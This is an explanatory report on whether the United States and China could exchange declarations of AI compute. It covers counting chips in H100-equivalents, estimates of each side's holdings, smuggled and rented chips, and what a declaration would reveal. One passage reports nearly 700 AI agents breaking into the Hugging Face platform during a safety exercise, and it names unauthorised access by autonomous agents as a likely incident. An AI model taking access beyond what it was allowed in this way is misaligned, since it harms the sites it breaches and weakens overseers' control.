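# Unequal AI Compute and Bargaining over Mutual State Declarations

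## What is a mutual declaration of AI compute, and does one exist?

A mutual declaration of AI compute is an exchange in which governments give each other comparable statements, called reciprocal declarations, of how much computing hardware they hold for artificial intelligence. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house and power them. Washington and Moscow exchanged counts of missiles and launchers in this way from the 1970s on, but no two governments are publicly known to have done so for AI compute.

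The idea mainly concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which regard each other as rivals. The United States has far more chips than China. In discussions of this subject, the two are therefore called the leader and the laggard, terms that refer only to the size of their chip stocks.

### Chips and the unit for counting them

Engineers train a model by feeding it text or other data while the hardware gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the model's predictions. They measure this work in arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models starts to apply at training runs of 10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia processor that became the industry's standard chip in 2023, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the practical rate,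 a cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A cluster of 10,000 would take almost ten months, long enough for the owner of the larger cluster to train ten such models one after another.

Chips still matter after training because every answer a model gives takes further computation. The stock of chips therefore limits how many people the model can serve, or how many copies can work at once as agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). A state with fewer chips can make up some of the difference with good algorithms, good data and skilled staff, but these are hard to quantify. Proposals for transparency between states often start with chips because they are physical objects that are made, sold and installed, which makes them easier to count.

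Counting chips alone would be misleading because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance. Nvidia rates its older A100 at 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format, a little under a third of the H100's speed. A state with 100,000 A100s and 50,000 H100s thus owns 150,000 chips but only about 81,500 H100-equivalents. The conversion misses some differences between chips. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent even though it runs many models faster. Two governments would have to settle such matters by agreeing on a counting rule, which specifies what goes into the total and in which unit.

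### Declaring, verifying and limiting

Declaring a stock of AI compute, verifying the declaration, limiting the stock and limiting its use are separate commitments, and a government can accept one and refuse the rest. For example, a government could declare its stock by giving its rival a document stating that it had 500,000 H100-equivalents on 1 January. The declaration would be complete once the rival received the document.

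Verification is the rival's attempt to check whether the figure is true. Its analysts might compare the 500,000 with chip makers' sales, satellite images of data centres, or the electricity the centres use. The satellites are part of what arms controllers call national technical means, a state's own intelligence collection. The two governments might also agree to let inspectors in, which requires much more trust, or at least more negotiation, than handing over a declaration.

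A government that accepts a limit on its stock promises not to exceed a set amount in the future, such as 600,000 H100-equivalents. Both sides need a starting figure before they can argue about a ceiling, so a limit usually depends on a declaration. A declaration doesn't commit a state to any limit, so a state that declares 500,000 chips today can buy a million more tomorrow without breaking its word.

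Limits on use let states keep their chips but forbid certain uses, such as training runs above an agreed size or attacks launched without a human decision. Such a promise can work without anyone knowing how many chips a state has. But it is hard to check, because an inspector can count the chips in a hall without learning what they are computing.

On its own, a declaration sets a baseline against which both sides can judge later growth. It may also correct worst-case estimates. If American analysts estimate a rival's stock at between one and three million H100-equivalents, planners who fear a shortfall will prepare for three million. A declared figure of 1.5 million, if it fits the other evidence, gives them a reason to discard the top of the range. If it does not fit, they have a specific discrepancy to raise. A declaration can also raise estimates, and a state that learns it has underestimated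 its rival may build faster.

An unverified declaration cannot show that its total is complete, because a state can leave out hidden sites. It also does not restrain anyone. Its value depends on how much the recipient believes it, which depends on how much the recipient can already see.

### Whose chips?

A government could declare only the chips that it, its armed forces or its agencies own, or it could declare all the compute under its jurisdiction, including private chips. Companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta own most of the US hardware, so a declaration of state-owned chips alone would leave out nearly all the compute that makes the country the leader, including private capacity that the government rents. In China the line between state and private ownership is less clear, since state-owned telecommunications carriers and computing centres with local-government money also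 hold AI chips. A count of state-owned chips would probably cover a larger share of China's total than of America's.

Jurisdiction is also difficult, because chips, their owners and their users can be in different countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Those rented chips would be assigned to the host country if compute were counted by territory, but to China if it were counted by user.

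Governments also have to know how much compute there is before they can declare it. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed American companies to report the location and computing power of very large clusters to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Without a similar requirement, the US government could confidently declare its own agencies' compute, but it would have to rely on estimates and voluntary company reports for private chips.

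### The American-Chinese talks

The US and Chinese governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to the talks being run by diplomats and security officials who had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. The summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026 produced a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result, while the US at first issued no parallel statement.

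The dialogue became more concrete in September, as a by-product of trade negotiations. Chinese and US economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and assigned the dialogue to their chief negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* carried a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce that the two sides had already held a first session and would hold the next before the end of November.

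On 25 September, as Xi's state visit to Washington ended, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The Chinese government announced the same two things under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". About the difference, its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither government's passage on the dialogue mentions chips, data centres or computing capacity, nor does the short official notice in Xinhua's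 *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The incident channel would carry a different kind of information from a declaration of compute. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A government could warn of such an incident without disclosing how many chips it or its companies own. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic systems that oblige companies to report serious incidents, and a full declaration of compute would need the same kind of system for hardware. He also thought that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well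 the two sides protect sensitive information, and a list of data centres with their capacities is at least as sensitive as an incident report.

Bessent described what Washington wanted from the next round of talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel on serious incidents and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The account contains no proposal to exchange compute figures. Testing practices are much easier to share, because a government can explain how it examines a model without disclosing how much hardware is behind it.

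Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the two-day Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that ended that day. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention compute. A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details on what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

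Bessent was more specific, saying on television that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement after the talks included this. If the agreement holds, it is a narrow limit on use, restricting what a machine may decide without requiring either country to declare or limit its chips.

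No mutual declaration exists, and the published wording from September and November gives no sign that either government has proposed one. The "joint guardrails" could in principle come to include one, since nobody has said what they are. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve discussions. Writing in July, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, with no negotiated commitments and with export controls excluded. Compute figures would be hard to include in such a dialogue, because American export controls help determine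 how many advanced chips China has.

Asia Society sees a little more room for agreement. It expects a process lasting at least one to two years, with no single treaty at the end, but thinks this may produce narrow confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion without restricting forces. Exchanging compute figures could be one of these, though the measures it has in mind start with cybersecurity and biological misuse, which both governments already recognise as common dangers. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

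Any negotiator who proposed a declaration would face a problem that good drafting cannot remove, because equal duties to disclose would fall on unequal holdings. The leader would have to reveal a very large stock, most of it in private hands, while the laggard would have to reveal how far behind it is. Each would learn something different about the other, and each could fairly complain that the same obligation burdened it more. China already makes a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. Its leaders joined those of Russia and the United States in Shenzhen in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, yet Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) presents three-way negotiations as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. The leader in AI has its own reason to hesitate. "Whoever wins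 SI wins," Trump said on his return, and a president who believes that will want to know what he gets in return for disclosure.

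## How unequal are the holdings, and how well are they known?

According to the most detailed public estimate, five American technology companies owned about 14 times as much AI compute at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies combined. Counting the chips that Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1. The ratio is about 26 to 1 for what Nvidia and its main Chinese competitor, Huawei, will produce in 2026. Outside analysts worked out nearly all of these figures from company accounts, customs records, court papers and satellite images, and they know the American stock much better than the Chinese one.

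### Who owns the chips

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a database by a San Francisco research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch put the Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power in leading AI chips at just over 5%. In a follow-up, it calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so these five had about 14 million, including around five million at Google, and the Chinese companies had a little over one million.

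Epoch AI's analysts start from chip makers' revenue. For Nvidia, they divide AI hardware revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips, and check the result against Nvidia's own statement of how many it had shipped by October 2025. They then assign the chips to buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and market analysts' estimates.

The estimates are rough even for the United States. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the chips Google designs itself runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million range is larger than the total Epoch attributes to Chinese companies. In April 2026 Epoch corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of China's recorded stock. An error of that size barely changes the American share, but it would roughly double the Chinese total or reduce it to almost nothing.

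Both shares are also somewhat too low. The American one leaves out xAI, CoreWeave and every other owner outside the top five. The Chinese one covers Huawei's chips and official imports but not the chips of smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated these firms' output in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), and the total comes to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would add about one percentage point to China's share.

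### Where the chips are

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, from Oracle. Its chips could be counted as American based on who owns them, Malaysian based on where they are, or Chinese based on who uses them.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information about more than 500 large clusters. About 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also puts the American share of deployed AI compute at roughly 75%.

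American companies build many data centres abroad, which lowers the American share by location, while foreign-owned chips in the United States raise it. The distinction between location and ownership does little to explain why China has 15% of the clusters but only 5% of the chips by ownership, since most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. Differences in date and coverage probably matter more. The cluster data are from early 2025, before the largest American purchases, and cover only publicly described sites. They also include all hardware at those sites, even smuggled chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

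In October 2026 Epoch published a third kind of estimate, which follows chips through customs. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explained that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade records show where they go next. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

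The American share of new supply rose from 60 to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data reproduced in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

Converting chip counts into H100-equivalents can mislead. Before Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million of these chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. By arithmetic speed, they amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. The conversion probably overstates the capacity of Huawei's chips, because their software is less mature and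 they are likely to perform below their specifications.

### What each side is adding

Epoch AI's central estimates are that in 2026 Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would thus be less than 4% of Nvidia's in H100 equivalents, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Nvidia would make only about four times as many chips, but its average chip is several times faster.

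The analysts inferred Huawei's production from its supply of memory, the component that most limits it. They estimated that Huawei could equip 750,000 chips with slower memory that China makes in quantity. Another 430,000 would use up leftover stocks of Samsung memory and parts smuggled in during 2025. New high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Chinese factories, would be enough for about 320,000 more. Once the foreign stocks are gone, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

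Other analysts expect Huawei to make more chips. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, thought Huawei could make millions a year until memory ran short. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed two million for 2026, on what it called very aggressive assumptions, and still put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power. If Huawei made three million chips of the kind Epoch expects, twice the central estimate, it would reach about 8%. The choice of estimate therefore changes China's own total substantially but has very little effect on the ratio.

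Production differs from holdings because Nvidia sells all over the world, Huawei isn't China's only supplier, and Google and Amazon have their own chips. But production figures show how quickly an estimate or declaration of holdings would go out of date. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

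### The Chinese official figures

A figure attributed to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, appears to contradict all of this. It puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity at 39% and the United States' share at 31%. Chinese statistics use "intelligent computing" for work on AI accelerators, as distinct from general computing on ordinary servers. Whether the figure conflicts with Epoch's depends on its date, the hardware it includes and the number format used to measure speed.

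Another official number allows a partial check. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The number of chips this represents depends on the number format, which the comment doesn't give. The total would equal about 1.6 million H100s in the 16-bit format and about 24 million in the 32-bit format. The 32-bit reading is implausible because 24 million H100s would exceed the world's total supply of leading AI chips.

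A Chinese government figure of 1.6 million H100-equivalents would be close to foreign estimates such as ChinaTalk's, which puts the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, at 1.8 million. The dispute would then be about how much compute the rest of the world holds. If 1.6 million were 39% of the global total, that total would be about 4.1 million, less than Epoch's estimate for Google alone.

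So the 39% figure cannot describe the same stock at the same date as Epoch's data, unless Epoch has overestimated the American companies' holdings several-fold. It may come from an earlier year, when the gap was smaller. It may also be based on sales of AI servers, which would leave out the chips Google makes for its own use. Until someone compares the academy's definitions with Epoch's, the figure is weak evidence that China leads. The discrepancy does show that two governments could exchange percentages in good faith and each conclude that the other was lying.

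### Smuggled chips

Epoch's 5% figure for China's share of the world's stock excludes chips that entered China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the central estimate would raise China's share to between 8 and 9% and cut the American lead to about 8 to 1. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

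Epoch's analysts estimated the total in two ways. They first collected allegations, from indictments and press investigations, that chips had left legitimate supply chains. These covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a figure the analysts lowered to account for false or exaggerated claims and raised to account for undetected smuggling. Separately, they estimated the size of China's grey market from the number of dealers and how much they sold. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

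Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch used a range of 10 to 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, and a co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more processors than Nvidia could find at the company's sites. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of those processors reached China.

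Two other estimates fall in the same range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's model.

Government trade statistics offer a more independent check because they don't depend on which smugglers get caught. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap represents the same mix of chips as the alleged Supermicro shipments, it would equal about 180,000 H100s. The gap doesn't prove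 smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently, and some of these servers may already be in the count of alleged cases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and believes its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

### Rented, stored and classified chips

Rented capacity is even harder to estimate. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms remotely use about one million H100-equivalents of foreign compute, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Adding the chips inside China brought the total to 2.8 million. The newsletter asked the four main American cloud providers how much of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the answer to between 670,000 and 9 million.

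If ChinaTalk's middle figure is right, American users have access to about five times as much compute as Chinese users. In October the Institute for Progress gave a higher total for China, estimating that it had 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about one million were rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The increase may reflect both growth during the year and differences in method. The institute also estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training as China. Training needs large, tightly connected clusters, which are difficult to build from scattered or smuggled chips.

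ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, also put the rented share at about a fifth, down from more than a third in its April estimate. Under the American rule of 16 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The Commerce Department may treat a data centre that won't identify its customers as a violator. Enforcing the rule could reduce Chinese access and give Washington its first systematic record of who rents what.

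Chips in storage raise a smaller problem. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker records the sale, which may be months before anyone switches it on, and it leaves out unsold stock. Nvidia has made 250,000 H200s for the Chinese market, according to the Institute for Progress. That is roughly a fifth of the Chinese companies' recorded stock, so the total depends noticeably on whether such chips are counted when Nvidia makes them, when they enter China or when they are switched on.

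Satellite images can help estimate the compute at large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses cooling towers and parked cars to date the opening of each building at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the largest American site's. The images show how much heat a building can shed, but the estimate relies on company and local reports for the type of chip and how full the racks were.

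Classified sites could escape this kind of search, especially if they are small or share a building with ordinary servers. They should distort the totals less than one might expect, because an American intelligence agency's Nvidia chips still appear in Nvidia's revenue, and Huawei needs memory for a military customer's chips as it does for any other customer's. Sales data would therefore capture much of the hardware but assign it to the wrong owner or to none. It would miss chips that a state smuggled in or built in secret.

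### The state-owned share

Epoch's data don't separate state-owned from private chips in either country. Its "China" category covers all chips that buyers in mainland China acquired through official channels, so it combines private companies such as Alibaba with the state telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Epoch has left a breakdown by customer for later work. The American national laboratories are in a residual category, "Other", with small cloud firms and ordinary businesses.

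The US federal government's own chips are probably a small part of the American total. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 AMD processors, each rated roughly as fast as an H100. Ten such machines would equal about 3% of what the five big companies own. That figure leaves out the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the Energy Department has since ordered larger systems.

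China's state-owned share is harder to bound because it depends on whether telecom operators count as state owners, since they are state-controlled but sell computing commercially. Either way, the ratio for state-owned compute could be very different from the ratios below, which are calculated from rounded figures.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
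| Company-owned chips | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 14 : 1 | Epoch AI |
| Company-owned chips, with smuggled chips added | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | 8–9% | 8 : 1 | Epoch AI |
| Destination of new compute | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | 7 : 1 | Epoch AI |
| Location of known large clusters | Early 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | 5 : 1 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
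| Compute available to users, with rented chips | April 2026 | 13–15 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | 5 : 1 | ChinaTalk, with Epoch's totals |
| Compute for training | October 2026 | – | – | 16 : 1 | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews |
| Yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei, by computing power | 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 26 : 1 | Epoch AI |
| Yearly output of Nvidia and Huawei, by number of chips | 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 4 : 1 | Epoch AI |
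| "Intelligent computing" capacity | Uncertain | 31% | 39% | 0.8 : 1 | Attributed to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

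## What would each side give away by declaring?

A government that declares its AI compute loses something only if its rival learns something new and useful from the declaration. The leader would worry about revealing where its valuable targets are, how much compute its military uses, how fast it is expanding and the exact size of its lead, which may alarm its rival. The laggard would worry about revealing how far behind it is, how well its chip factories work and whether it holds smuggled chips. The leader could use these facts to work out which of its export controls are effective.

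How much a side gives away depends heavily on how detailed its declaration is. A single national total reveals no locations, while a list of sites with the type of chip at each reveals nearly everything. It also depends on what the rival's intelligence services have already found, which may be more than outside analysts know. ChinaTalk, for example, expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's compute. Neither government can read the other's classified files, so each has to guess how much its declaration would add to what the other already knows.

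### What the leader would expose

An attacker could use an accurate list of American data centres as a list of targets, and a few sites would matter far more than the rest. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site. That is roughly as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined had acquired through official channels by the end of 2025. Data centres are also fragile, because they need constant power and cooling, and much of the cooling equipment is outdoors.

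Epoch already publishes satellite images and capacity estimates for large sites such as Colossus 2, so declaring them would reveal little. A state would give away more by declaring sites that look ordinary from above, such as a government cluster inside a commercial data centre.

The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although each could have used the information for targeting and Moscow had long kept such facts secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite this precedent in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and suggest that states could reduce the same danger to data centres through deterrence and shielding.

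The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can live with the risk of disclosing locations, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Engineers designed missile silos to withstand nearby nuclear explosions, and both countries kept other missiles on submarines whose positions they did not share. Ordinary data centres have no such protection, and an attacker might expect a milder response to sabotaging one than to striking a nuclear base. Baker and colleagues themselves include cyber and physical attacks among the possible penalties for breaking an AI agreement, and note that known cluster locations could inform enforcement.

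Foreign analysts know much less about the scale of American military use. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership of compute less sensitive than its use, because a record of use would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithms that a rival could exploit directly. The distinction is weaker for military chips, since anyone who learns that the armed forces own 50,000 H100s also learns something about their use. Public contracts reveal little about these chips. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, but that ceiling covers all kinds of cloud services and so gives almost no information about AI chips.

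The narrowest declaration, a count of state-owned chips, could be surprisingly awkward for Washington. It looks modest because it leaves out nearly all the country's hardware, but it isolates the part that outsiders find hardest to estimate. A total for all chips on American territory would be far larger but would not show the military share separately.

The pace of American expansion is close to public knowledge, because listed companies report their sales and spending to investors. Epoch AI could tell, for example, that Broadcom's shipments of the TPU, the AI chip it makes with Google, had risen by about 65% in one quarter to roughly 800,000, and that the computing power shipped had doubled. More is known about future growth in the United States than in China. When Federal Reserve staff charted planned AI clusters up to 2030, they left China out because they had too little information about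 its projects. A duty to declare planned sites would therefore reveal little new about the United States but a good deal about China.

An official figure for the American lead would also not surprise anyone in Beijing who follows the public estimates. In *Shared safety responsibility*, an article in the state-run China Daily, the Fudan University scholar Cai (2026) accepts that the United States has an advantage in multiple fields of AI. But the figure might surprise people who rely on the Chinese statistic that puts China ahead in "intelligent computing".

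An American declaration could also harden existing suspicions in China. In September, Chinese state media attacked the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI for proposing to moderate the development of advanced AI. China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An official American statement of a lead of 5 to 1 or 14 to 1 would give state media a number to quote, particularly if it came with a proposal that both sides stop building.

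How alarming the number is depends on what people think compute can do. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement in AI. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, but a government that takes the scenario seriously has an obvious reason to care who owns most of the chips. Official warnings have so far focused on models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to critical infrastructure, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The danger from both models comes from their capabilities, and he could learn little about those from a chip count.

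### What the laggard would expose

Beijing makes some of its computing figures public. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that a state programme aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second, in 2025. His counts for 2023 include 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. Such totals sound impressive and are hard to compare with foreign ones. Declaring a total in H100-equivalents would be less comfortable for Beijing, because anyone could compare it with the American figure.

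American supporters of export controls already use the gap as an argument for them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. It adds that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If China declared a total that confirmed the shortage, the Council could cite Beijing's figure instead of its own estimates.

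Satellites have already reduced what China can hide about its large sites. Epoch AI followed construction at Horinger from October 2023 and estimates that its capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. It expects 141,000 in early 2028. It bases the share of racks in use on a reported rate of about 76% for the wider district. If China declared Horinger, it would confirm a site that is already visible and reveal how many chips Huawei had managed to supply to it.

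Numbers of this kind could expose a factory's yield, meaning the share of its chips that work. Chip makers guard this figure closely. Suppose American analysts know from equipment sales that Chinese factories processed 30,000 silicon wafers in a year, each with room for 80 processors, or 2.4 million in all. If China declared 600,000 new chips, each containing two of these processors, the analysts could conclude that about half the processors had worked. They couldn't do this with a single total in H100-equivalents, because it would mix domestic chips with imported ones.

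A count by chip type would also let Washington check whether its restrictions on memory still work. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huawei's output in 2027 would be an early test of that forecast.

China would probably give away the most by declaring its smuggled chips, because foreign analysts know so little about them. CNAS calculated that, even if its median estimate of smuggling in 2024 is right, smugglers supplied anywhere from 1 to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year. Court cases leave similar gaps. According to Epoch AI, the indictment in the Supermicro case explicitly traces only $510 million of the alleged $2.5 billion worth of hardware to China.

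Even declaring only a total would narrow the range of outside estimates. Suppose China declared 1.9 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Official imports and the known output of Chinese chip designers account for about 1.2 million. The other 700,000 must have been smuggled or made by Chinese factories that were more productive than foreigners believed, and Washington could not tell which. A list of chip models would largely resolve that uncertainty. American rules barred the sale of Nvidia's B200 to China in 2025, so every B200 on the list would have been smuggled. Epoch estimates that the B200 and its successor, the B300, made up roughly half of the chips smuggled that year, and so more than half of the smuggled computing power.

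According to Epoch, reselling such chips is legal within China, so owners would risk little at home by admitting to them. The harm would come from American enforcement. The remaining gaps in American controls include resale through companies in third countries and unresolved screening requirements for overseas chip factories, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). With chip models and delivery dates, investigators could start to work out which gap each site's chips had come through.

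Some of what China would give away is already public. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of diversion, and a senior Commerce Department official has contradicted him. A Chinese declaration that included restricted chips would settle that dispute, and China could no longer rely on Huang's statement.

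### Why a weaker state may prefer ambiguity

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied this preference in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a strong state faces a weaker one that may have acquired dangerous weapons. The weaker state can refuse inspections and leave the strong one in doubt. They found that this doubt can substitute for the weapons.

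Suppose, as a simplified example, that the strong state would gain 1 unit by attacking an unarmed rival and lose 4 by attacking an armed one. It should attack only if it thinks the chance that the rival is armed is below one in five. If it puts the chance at one in three and cannot check, it does not attack, and even an unarmed rival is safe. Compulsory inspections would expose an unarmed rival to attack and so give it a reason to arm. The strong state can therefore also benefit from ambiguity if the rival arms less because of it, but it must accept not knowing whether the rival is armed.

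Ambiguity can also backfire. American investigators concluded after the invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had let doubts about his weapons persist partly to deter Iran. The US government had used the same doubts to justify the war.

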